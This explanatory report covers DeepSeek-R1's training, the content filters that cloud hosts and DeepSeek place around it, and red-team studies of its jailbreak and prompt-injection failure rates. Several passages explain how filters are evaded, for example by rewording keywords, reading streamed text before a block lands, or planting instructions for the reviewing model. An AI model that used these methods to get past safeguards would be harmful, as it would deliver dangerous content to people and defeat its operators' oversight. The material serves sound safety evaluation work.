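# DeepSeek-R1 on cloud platforms: content filters, guardrails and Microsoft's retrained version

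## DeepSeek-R1 and the layers between a model and its users

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers, and on competition mathematics it scored about level with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. OpenAI kept o1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, but DeepSeek (2025) published R1's under the MIT licence, so anyone may download, run and alter them, and build products on them.

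Running R1 takes more hardware than most people own, so many users reach it through a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Microsoft and Amazon both began hosting R1 within ten days of its release. A host can also add a wrapper, which is software that sits between the model and the user and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The wrapper consists mainly of content filters that check prompts and responses. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model produces it and the wrapper doesn't block it, so the safety of hosted R1 depends on both DeepSeek's training and the host's filters.

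### How DeepSeek trained the weights

R1 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or a piece of a word). DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Everything particular to R1 came from post-training, the further training of an existing model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes that post-training stage by stage.

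R1's training began with a short round of fine-tuning on "cold-start" examples. DeepSeek produced these using R1-Zero, an experimental model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The team ran it on thousands of problems several times each, discarded the attempts with wrong answers or messy formatting, and used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to tidy up the rest. Fine-tuning the base model on these examples gave it a readable, first-person style of reasoning.

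Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems came next. For each question the model writes 16 attempts, and a program checks each attempt against the known answer or, for code, against a set of tests. Each attempt then receives a score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. The reward at this stage is for correct answers, the right format and sticking to one language. It does not account for whether the content is harmful.

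The third stage was a much larger round of fine-tuning, on 804,745 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct solutions from the previous stage's model, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar work. Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the total. Guo and colleagues list no separate safety category, but the non-reasoning portion reuses data from DeepSeek-V3's training, some of which may have shown the model how to refuse requests.

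DeepSeek trained R1 explicitly for safety only in the last stage, a second run of reinforcement learning. This stage still included reasoning problems, and for other requests DeepSeek used reward models, which are separate networks that score a response. To build the safety reward model, the team collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The training questions included 12,000 on harmlessness. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, while the safety reward model also evaluated the reasoning.

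The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the helpfulness and safety rewards applied only in the last 400, because the team found that longer training against a reward model may teach the model to exploit the scorer's flaws. If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier run, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions of all kinds, including safety questions. R1's weights therefore had some safety training, but it came late and was limited compared with the training in mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues rate the resulting safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, although the bare model responded unsafely to most of the jailbreak prompts they tried.

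### What a download contains, and what hosting changes

Someone who downloads R1 gets the weights, with whatever refusals DeepSeek trained into them, and a licence to change them. DeepSeek's model card lists the full model at 671 billion parameters, with a context length of 128,000 tokens. The download does not include the filter, which DeepSeek calls its risk control system, that the company runs around its own R1 service. Guo and colleagues point out that locally run copies lack this filter and advise developers to add something comparable. They also warn that further fine-tuning could undo the safety training. Because the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them.

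A host starts from the same public weights. On 29 January 2025, GitHub (2025), the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, listed R1 as a public preview. Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that Microsoft also added it to Azure, its cloud platform, at the same time. A day later, R1 reached Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out AI models. It was first available there through the Bedrock Marketplace, which Amazon says lets customers run models on infrastructure they manage themselves. In March, AWS added a fully managed version, with Amazon running the machines, and announced it in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*.

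On 17 April 2025, GitHub added MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's retrained version of R1. On 4 June, it added R1-0528, DeepSeek's own update. Their weights differ from those of the January model, so a test result for one version may not hold for the others.

People who use R1 on Amazon Bedrock avoid sending their prompts to a company in China, as they would on DeepSeek's own website. This doesn't require a filter, because the model's weights are numbers in a file and cannot send data by themselves. The prompts go to Amazon instead, and AWS states that it shares neither prompts nor responses with the companies that make the models.

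Copying the model's file to a computer in Virginia changes none of the numbers in it, so the model is just as likely to explain how to make a weapon as it was before. The launch announcements treat harmful output separately from data security. On Bedrock, encryption and access controls are available by default, while AWS recommends that customers set up content filtering. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog* describes a content filter that is on by default and can be turned off.

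### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user asks a hosted copy of R1 for a program that secretly records everything someone types. The request first goes through the prompt filter, which is part of the wrapper. On Azure, Microsoft runs the prompt through a group of classifiers, models that only sort text into categories such as violence or self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the models that Azure sells directly, the service returns an error instead of an answer if the classifiers flag the prompt.

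Bedrock makes this check only if the customer has attached a guardrail, Amazon's name for a set of filters the customer configures. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service tests the prompt against all the guardrail's filters at the same time. If any filter finds a violation, the service discards the model's run and returns a message the customer chose in advance.

If the prompt passes, it goes to R1, which writes its reasoning between a pair of markers and then its final answer. If R1 declines to write the program, the refusal comes from its training, so a copy on a private machine with no filters could refuse in the same way.

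The response filter, also part of the wrapper, comes next. Azure withholds a response that its classifiers flag and marks it as filtered. But many applications stream their output, showing text while the model is still producing it. For these applications, Azure releases the response in segments and stops when it detects a violation, so the user may already have read the earlier segments, which with R1 are reasoning text. A Bedrock guardrail can replace the whole response with the preset message or mask sensitive details in it. A response with no violation goes to the application unchanged.

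On Azure, if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The only sign is an error note in the data returned with the response, which a developer could easily miss. Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, separate "model-level" defences, which alter the model itself, from "system-level" defences, which add safety measures on top of it. This roughly matches the distinction between weights and wrapper. However, they count a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text, as model-level, although a host can add one without changing the weights. They also note that a jailbroken model can help the user get past a response filter, for instance by encoding its answer. They conclude that filters work best in combination with defences inside the model.

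### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

The plain request for a keystroke recorder is a direct request, meaning a harmful question asked without trickery. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play, and programs find others. GCG, an automated method in the comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, repeatedly alters a prompt to make the model more likely to produce a chosen piece of text. It decides which alterations to try using gradients, which a program can compute only with access to the model's weights.

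An attacker who wants to use GCG on a closed model has to develop the prompt on another model and hope it carries over. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can search for a jailbreak on a private copy and then try it on a hosted one, where it would still have to get past the host's filters.

Testing a system by trying to make it misbehave is called red teaming, and its usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produces the harmful content sought. Take a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that supplies $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a target model $f$. Then

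$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Direct requests count as a method too, and testers use them as a baseline for the jailbreaks. The target $f$ can be the bare model or the model with its filters on, and the two can give very different rates for the same weights.

The rate also depends on other choices, such as what counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if the code it wrote would not run. Their rate therefore measures how often a model tries to comply, and a high rate does not show that its answers would have worked.

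They also found that the number of tokens a tester lets the model write could shift the rates in earlier studies by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens on one set of contest mathematics problems. It writes far less for easy questions, but a limit of 512 could still cut it off before it begins its answer.

The choice of classifier can also change the results, so two teams can report different rates for the same model without either having made a mistake. When Guo and colleagues reran the benchmark on R1, they judged a scorer built on the small model Llama 2 13B unreliable and used GPT-4o instead.

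The benchmark, HarmBench, is a public set of 510 harmful requests for comparing models. Of these, 110 include an image, so they are not useful for testing R1 on text. The other 400 fall into three kinds.

| Kind | Requests | What the tester sends | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A harmful request that stands on its own | The model does what the request asks, or clearly tries to |
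| Contextual | 100 | A harmful request with background text, such as a voter's profile and a request for an email that will mislead her about election fraud | The same |
| Copyright | 100 | A request for copyrighted text | The response contains the copyrighted text itself |

The contextual requests come closest to cases where the model gives a wrongdoer something new. In a small check reported in HarmBench, one author searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three datasets. The search found answers to about half of the requests from two older datasets and to none of HarmBench's contextual ones. Across the models in the study, attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on the other kinds. They succeeded less often on copyright requests, partly because an attempt alone does not count as a success for those requests.

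A single HarmBench score combines results from different kinds of requests. A quarter of the text requests concern copyright, so a model that recites song lyrics on demand can look unsafe overall even if it reliably refuses to help with weapons. A tester who uses only the standard requests will get a different score for the same model and may still call it a HarmBench score.

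## How R1 behaves under attack without added protection

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that they had attacked R1 with 50 requests from HarmBench and that it had answered all of them. Fortune (2025) covered the result that weekend.

### The Cisco test

Most of the Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. They picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests at random, covering six kinds of harm, including cybercrime and misinformation. They gave each request to a program that automatically searches for a jailbreak. Software flagged refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50.

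The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so another tester who sends the same prompt should get much the same response.

Cisco defined the attack success rate as the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak. A request counted after one success, no matter how many attempts had failed first. An attempt succeeded if it produced an "affirmative answer", whether or not that answer would have worked.

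Fifty successes out of fifty don't prove that R1 would give way on every request. Suppose the search program can break R1 on a proportion $p$ of requests like these. The chance that 50 requests drawn at random all succeed is then $p^{50}$. A 95% confidence interval includes every value of $p$ for which that chance is at least 2.5%:

$$p^{50} \geq 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \geq 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929$$

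R1 could therefore resist about 7 in 100 requests and still occasionally fail to resist any in a test. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled. A weaker search program or a different mix of requests could give a lower attack success rate.

Cisco ran the same attack on five other models. The table gives results for four of them, with intervals from the exact binomial method.

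| Model | Developer | Requests broken, out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The fifth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These figures come from Cisco's chart, parts of which appear in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. A reader also quoted GPT-4o's figure in a comment under Cisco's post.

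R1 did worst, but only two requests separate it from Llama 3.1 405B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is 37 requests, which is far too large to be due to chance.

### A fixed set of jailbreaks

In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the full R1 on a larger set of 810 ready-made jailbreak prompts from the WildGuard dataset, with GPT-4o judging the responses. Most of the team works at the University of California, but two members are at Cisco Research and Cisco paid for part of the project, so the study isn't entirely independent of the first one. The attacks succeeded 73.9% of the time. Elsewhere, the team rates 33.2% of R1's final answers on this dataset as safe, which would put the success rate nearer 67%.

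Either figure is well short of 100%, and the difference in method could account for that. A fixed prompt gets no second chance, while a search program can keep trying. If each attempt on a request succeeded with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If attempts were independent and $p = 0.74$, at least one of four would succeed 99.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. But the calculation shows how 74% and 100% can both fairly describe the same weights. The fixed-set result is closer to what a casual user with a copied jailbreak would achieve, and the search result is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

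Zhou and colleagues also tested requests without a jailbreak. These included 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts, based on government regulations and company policies, and 377 requests for help with cyberattacks. In both sets, they counted a response as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. The last column below covers prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the model's input to override what the developer or user wanted. All figures are percentages of cases in which the model failed.

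| Model | AIR-Bench requests | Cyberattack requests | Jailbreak prompts | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4 | 92.6 | 73.9 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 34.3 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 54.0 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 72.9 | 82.1 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini | 29.9 | 19.1 | 56.6 | 15.5 |

R1 gave some help with nearly half the AIR-Bench requests and more than nine in ten of the cyberattack requests, so for many purposes nobody would need to jailbreak it. OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did much better on both and still answered most harmless requests. Of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, it complied fully with 92.8%, compared with 96% for R1. But o3-mini failed on more than half of the jailbreak prompts, where R1 did best of the four models with public weights.

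An attack success rate counts a vague unsafe answer the same as a detailed one. Zhou and colleagues took AIR-Bench requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and used two reward models to score how helpful the answers were, and R1's answers scored higher. In a separate test, the models tried to deceive a simulated victim over several messages, and another model graded their skill from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 2.17. R1's failures may do more damage than a weaker model's, even when both fail equally often. The team also found that R1's reasoning text was less safe than its final answers.

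### Did cheap training cause the weakness?

As a possible explanation for its result, Cisco wrote that the methods DeepSeek used to train R1 cheaply, reportedly for about $6 million, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the model checking its own written reasoning) and distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

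Cisco's own chart makes this explanation hard to accept. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o did almost as badly as R1, though they are not reasoning models and neither came from a company with a small budget. The model that resisted best, o1-preview, is a reasoning model. Several readers made similar objections under Cisco's post, and CX Today also observed that R1 was not considerably worse than Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Distillation can't have weakened R1 either, because, as Cisco itself explains, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1.

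Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is a better test of whether reasoning training simply broke R1's safety, since DeepSeek built both on the same base model and trained R1 more heavily in reasoning. If it had, V3 should have done better on every test. In Zhou and colleagues' results, R1 resisted jailbreak prompts better than V3 and did better on the AIR-Bench requests, but it did worse on cyberattack requests and prompt injection.

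Studies of other models also don't show that reasoning generally makes a model easier to attack. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones and found that attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models, at an average of 42.5% compared with 45.5%, though the result varied a good deal between kinds of attack. Cisco later tested 15 closed models and found that multi-turn attacks on one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, succeeded 45 percentage points less often when its reasoning mode was on.

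Cisco's argument is stronger for the distilled models. DeepSeek made the 70-billion-parameter version by fine-tuning a Llama model on R1's outputs, and Zhou and colleagues found that it failed more often than Llama 3.3 70B on harmful requests that used no jailbreak. They think the fine-tuning may have undone some of Llama's safety training. For R1 itself, they suggest that DeepSeek simply didn't do enough safety training. That fits DeepSeek's own account, in which explicit safety training came only in the last stage. The attack results can't show whether DeepSeek was saving money or just had other priorities.

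Cisco sells third-party guardrails, which it recommends to businesses in its report, and it says the test used methods similar to those in its AI Defense product. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Cisco's explanation and advice, but it doesn't change the count of 50 out of 50. Zhou and colleagues also found that most jailbreaks worked on the model.

### The US government's evaluation

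The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were R1, the updated R1-0528 and the later V3.1. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST released the main results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

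When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the January version presumably did no better. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives slightly different figures from the same evaluation. With public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%. These ranges may cover other models or sets of requests.

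This evaluation had a political context, just as Cisco's had a commercial one. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in NIST's announcement the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates". A gap of 86 percentage points is far too wide for presentation to explain. The more serious concern is that CAISI may not have tested the two groups of models under the same conditions.

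CAISI also tested the models as agents, giving each model tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. An attacker can plant instructions in material that an agent reads but its user didn't write, which CAISI calls agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the user, who asked for nothing harmful, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Testers measure hijacking in simulated environments so that the attacks do no real harm. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich. It has four environments with simulated tools, covering office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. In the DeepSeek evaluation, which also used a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details.

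Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the leading American models. That ratio doesn't give the failure rate of either group. Ticong gives rates for one task, stealing two-factor login codes, which "DeepSeek R1" attempted in 37% of tests and the American models in 4%. She doesn't specify which version of R1 was tested.

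Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller gap in their text-only tests of indirect injection. Attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time on R1 and 43.6% on o3-mini. Their American model was older than CAISI's and also resisted attacks poorly. The factor of 12 may reflect progress at OpenAI and Anthropic during 2025 as much as any special weakness in R1. R1's rate was about the same as V3's 61.8%.

### Bare weights against filtered services

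Testing R1 on a private machine, without a host's filter, is the right way to find out what DeepSeek's training achieved. Outsiders can't test a closed model this way because they have to use the developer's service, where a filter may block a request before it reaches the model.

Ticong writes that CAISI ran all the models from local weights. That can't be right for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose developers don't release the weights. In a later evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI says it downloaded the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4, and ran them on its own servers without additional filters. It reached the American models through cloud services and left their developers' filters on for the safety tests. CAISI warns that the Chinese models might score differently, especially on safety, if used through a hosting company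 or their developer's own service.

If CAISI worked the same way in 2025, the 94% figure is for R1-0528's weights alone, while the 8% figure is for American models that mostly had filters as well. The comparison is relevant to a company deciding whether to run R1 on its own machines without protection. A customer who uses R1 through a host with effective filters might see a much lower rate than 94%.

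*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a filter can matter in a comparison of model safety. Researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville used a program to generate 1,260 unsafe prompts, three for every combination of 14 kinds of harm, six writing styles and five forms of persuasion. The full R1 was too large for their server, so they ran the distilled 70B model there instead. They used a test version of o3-mini through OpenAI's service. GPT-3.5 judged the responses, and the researchers then checked by hand every response it marked unsafe or uncertain. They did not check the responses it marked safe, so they may have missed some failures.

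The team confirmed 151 unsafe responses from the distilled R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%). But OpenAI's service had rejected 565 of the prompts as policy violations, apparently before o3-mini processed them, and the team counted all of these as safe. O3-mini's own unsafe rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if it would have refused all 565, to 46% (580 of 1,260), if it would have answered them all unsafely. The distilled R1's 12% is within that range, so the test can't establish which model's weights are safer.

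The low end is more plausible. Of the 695 prompts that reached o3-mini, only 2.2% drew an unsafe response, although the filter had probably removed the most blatant ones. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their o3-mini result as an assessment of OpenAI's whole system.

The Cisco test also leaves unclear whether filters affected the results. Cisco credits o1's resistance to its "model guardrails", but a tester working through OpenAI's service can't easily tell whether the model refused or a filter intervened. Cisco also doesn't state whether it ran R1's weights itself or used an online service. If it used DeepSeek's own service, some filtering may have been in place and failed.

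Some models with public weights resist attacks without a filter. One of CAISI's American models, gpt-oss, has public weights, and if Ticong's range of 5 to 12% includes it, such a model can resist attacks far better than R1 did without added protection. CAISI's later evaluation offers firmer evidence. It tested GLM-5.2 with no added filter on 30 malicious hacking requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It did worse on sensitive biology questions, answering more often than the American models did.

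CAISI adds that prompt attacks show only the minimum risk from a model with public weights, because someone with a private copy can also alter the weights to remove the model's refusals. A host that controls its own copy can prevent customers from altering it.

DeepSeek's 2026 models show much the same pattern. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, found that V4 Pro was safer than its predecessor. But jailbreaks that adapted to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points.

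## DeepSeek's own filter, measured on and off

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the risk control system that filters its own R1 service. The weights were the same both times, so any difference beyond chance comes from the filter. Guo and colleagues give the results in the safety report accompanying the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Under jailbreaks, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, almost entirely by replacing them with refusals.

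### How the risk control system works

After R1 answers in each round of conversation, a program compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in conversations about ethical and safety issues. If it finds a match, it flags the exchange as potentially unsafe; otherwise, the answer stands.

The service sends a flagged exchange to DeepSeek-V3, the company's non-reasoning model. The prompt tells V3 to act as a content safety manager and contains the user's question, R1's response and 11 numbered safety standards. V3 writes an analysis, then lists the numbers of any standards the response violates, or -1 if there are none. The service uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

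The first standard covers jailbreaks, including role-play and leading questions, and counts unsafe content as a violation even if R1 attached a disclaimer. Others cover advice on weapons, drugs and hacking, as well as hate, self-harm and false medical claims. Some have little to do with the harms in HarmBench. For example, V3 should flag a response if R1 predicts a stock market crash within six months, promises to send an email for the user, or explains how to get around network restrictions.

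The second standard requires responses to follow local policies and laws, which in China include political censorship. A week after R1's release, Fortune (2025) reported that when R1 was asked about Tiananmen Square, it began writing an account of the 1989 massacre, but the app then deleted the text and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope." That fits a filter that withdraws finished or half-finished answers, although Fortune could not see which part of the service was responsible.

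### Where it can fail

An unsafe answer disappears only if both stages work:

$$P(\text{withdrawn}) = P(\text{keyword match}) \times P(\text{V3 finds a violation} \mid \text{keyword match})$$

The program checks only the user's message for keywords, not R1's answer. Someone who wants a keystroke recorder could ask for a program that keeps a diary of everything typed on a shared computer. If none of those words is on the list, V3 never checks the code that R1 writes, however obvious its purpose. Misspellings cause the same problem. DeepSeek evidently expects this. In its user agreement, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it asks users not to get around its detection with "variants" of forbidden content.

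V3 can also misjudge an exchange that does reach it. V3 and R1 were trained from the same base model, so they may share blind spots. The review prompt also contains the attacker's words, which could include instructions meant for V3. Zhou and colleagues' prompt injections sometimes worked on V3, though it was not acting as a reviewer in those tests. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether the response V3 reviews includes R1's reasoning text or only the final answer.

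The filter's timing is a weakness even when V3 makes no mistakes. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues intercepted the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's, in March 2025. They sent 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in two forms of written Chinese, five times each. When DeepSeek's service blocked an answer partway through, the text already sent was on average close in length to a complete answer. The page then replaced that text with an error message, but the user's computer had already received it. Withdrawing a banned political opinion or a recipe for a poison at that point may be too late.

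The same study gives outside evidence of the live service's behavior, although it tested only V3, with web search on, and only on politics. DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 question versions at least once. It blocked some of them every time, before any search or answer began. Guo and colleagues describe no check at that stage, so the live service seems to have had at least one filter missing from their account.

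Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Across the five services, 349 questions had an answer blocked at least once, but only 29 had it blocked in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, and an output filter reacts to the wording. Ablove and colleagues also found that every question blocked at the input stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block by itself. They eventually got past the filters for every blocked question on all five services by altering or replacing sensitive words.

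### The test and its results

For its main test, DeepSeek sorted risky topics into 28 subcategories, such as gambling, privacy violations and religious discrimination. The team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each and translated them into English, giving 1,120 questions. To test jailbreaks, it collected 2,232 templates and randomly combined them with these questions.

The November 2024 version of GPT-4o placed each answer in one of three classes. An unsafe answer breaks ethical or safety standards. A safe answer responds to the question, acknowledges the risk and gives suitable cautions. A rejected answer is an irrelevant refusal from the model or a stock message from the filter. The team ranks rejected answers between safe and unsafe because a refusal usually doesn't warn the user about a danger, as a good answer can.

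Guo and colleagues report the unsafe and rejected shares. The safe share is whatever remains. All figures are percentages.

| R1 | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, filter off | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
| Direct requests, filter on | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| Change | -16.7 | +21.7 | -5.0 |
| Jailbreaks, filter off | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Jailbreaks, filter on | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
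| Change | -81.6 | +85.4 | -3.8 |

The filter only withdraws answers, so it can only move safe or unsafe answers into the rejected category. On direct requests, rejections rose by 21.7 percentage points, with 16.7 coming from unsafe answers and 5.0 from safe ones. Across the 1,120 questions, the filter removed about 187 answers that GPT-4o had judged unsafe and 56 it had judged safe, or about three safe answers for every ten unsafe ones.

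The trade-off looks much better under jailbreaks, where the filter removed more than 20 unsafe answers for each safe one. But R1 gave few safe answers to jailbreak prompts even without the filter, and the filter removed nearly a third of them. With the filter on, seven out of eight jailbreak prompts get a refusal.

With the filter on, the unsafe rate was lower under jailbreaks (4.3%) than on direct requests (8.5%), even though jailbreaks made R1 far more dangerous without the filter. There are a few possible reasons. A jailbreak template adds a lot of text to a short question, and some of it may match the keyword list. The review prompt also warns V3 specifically about jailbreaks. Or the unsafe answers to direct requests may be milder, such as a thoughtless generalisation about a nationality, which GPT-4o marks as unsafe and V3 lets pass. DeepSeek doesn't report how many exchanges each stage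 flagged, so it's unclear which reason matters most.

They do limit how often the keyword stage could have failed. The filter withdrew about 66% of the unsafe answers to direct requests and 95% of those under jailbreaks. Neither probability in the formula above can exceed 1, so the keyword list must have matched at least those shares of the exchanges, assuming both sets of figures describe much the same answers.

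Those are high rates for a list of words, but DeepSeek wrote both the list and the questions. It wrote the questions to cover the main risks in each field, so they are likely to contain terms that are also on the list.

### Which subjects the filter handles best

The results on direct requests vary by subject. The table gives percentages with the filter off and then on.

| Subject | Questions | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
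|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 320 | 19.7 → 9.1 | 3.8 → 17.2 | 76.5 → 73.7 |
| Illegal and criminal behaviour | 440 | 28.9 → 6.6 | 8.6 → 39.1 | 62.5 → 54.3 |
| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5 → 13.0 | 6.0 → 29.0 | 61.5 → 58.0 |
| Moral and ethical issues | 160 | 16.9 → 6.9 | 0.6 → 13.1 | 82.5 → 80.0 |

The filter had the largest effect on crime, where it removed more than three quarters of the unsafe answers. Safe answers also fell the most there, by 8.2 points. Crime has an obvious vocabulary of drugs, weapons and hacking, which suits a keyword list. Prejudice is harder to detect from the question, since a harmless-looking question about a group of people can draw a bigoted answer. The filter removed only a little over half of the unsafe answers in that category.

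Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal behaviour, the worst result of any model in the comparison. GPT-4o was next at 22.5%. Guo and colleagues write that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on these questions, but that is true only with the filter, which developers don't get when they download the weights.

### HarmBench and fifty languages

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, whose requests come from outside the company. R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it, so the filter's benefit isn't limited to DeepSeek's own test questions. If the score is simply the share of requests handled safely, the filter dealt with 84% of R1's failures. The score without the filter rises to 58.0 if the judge doesn't see the reasoning text.

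Copyright explains at most 25 of the 65 points R1 lost, although the team largely blames it for the low score because R1 will write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the text set, so even if R1 failed all of them, it lost the other 40 points on the remaining 300 requests. R1 therefore failed at least 53% of requests about other kinds of harm.

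Across six public benchmarks, including HarmBench, R1 averaged 95.0 with the filter and 85.9 without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, because DeepSeek gives only one score for each of the other five and uses it in both averages. Four of those five scores come from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford. The averages therefore don't measure the filter's effect on other kinds of questions, such as bias questions or harmless questions that sound dangerous.

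For a test in other languages, the team translated its own questions into 50 of them, using only a sample of the questions for the less common languages, and ended up with 9,330. A safe answer earned 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe answer 0. As a percentage of the maximum, the score is

$$S = \text{safe} + 0.8 \times \text{rejected}$$

where both terms are percentages of all answers. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter and 85.9% with it. (The second figure happens to equal R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks, but here higher is better.) The same formula applied to the Chinese and English results gives 73.7% and 86.0%, so on average R1 and its filter did about as well in the 50 languages as in the two that dominate its training.

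The filter helped in every language, but the gain was 17.7 points in Bengali and only 6.1 in Khmer. Guo and colleagues don't explain how a keyword list can cover 50 languages. The service might hold translated lists or translate messages before checking them.

This scoring favors filters. Withdrawing an unsafe answer gains 4 points and withdrawing a safe one loses 1, so a filter could remove three safe answers for every unsafe one and still raise the score. A service that refused every question would score 80%, higher than R1's weights scored by answering.

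### How far to trust the comparison

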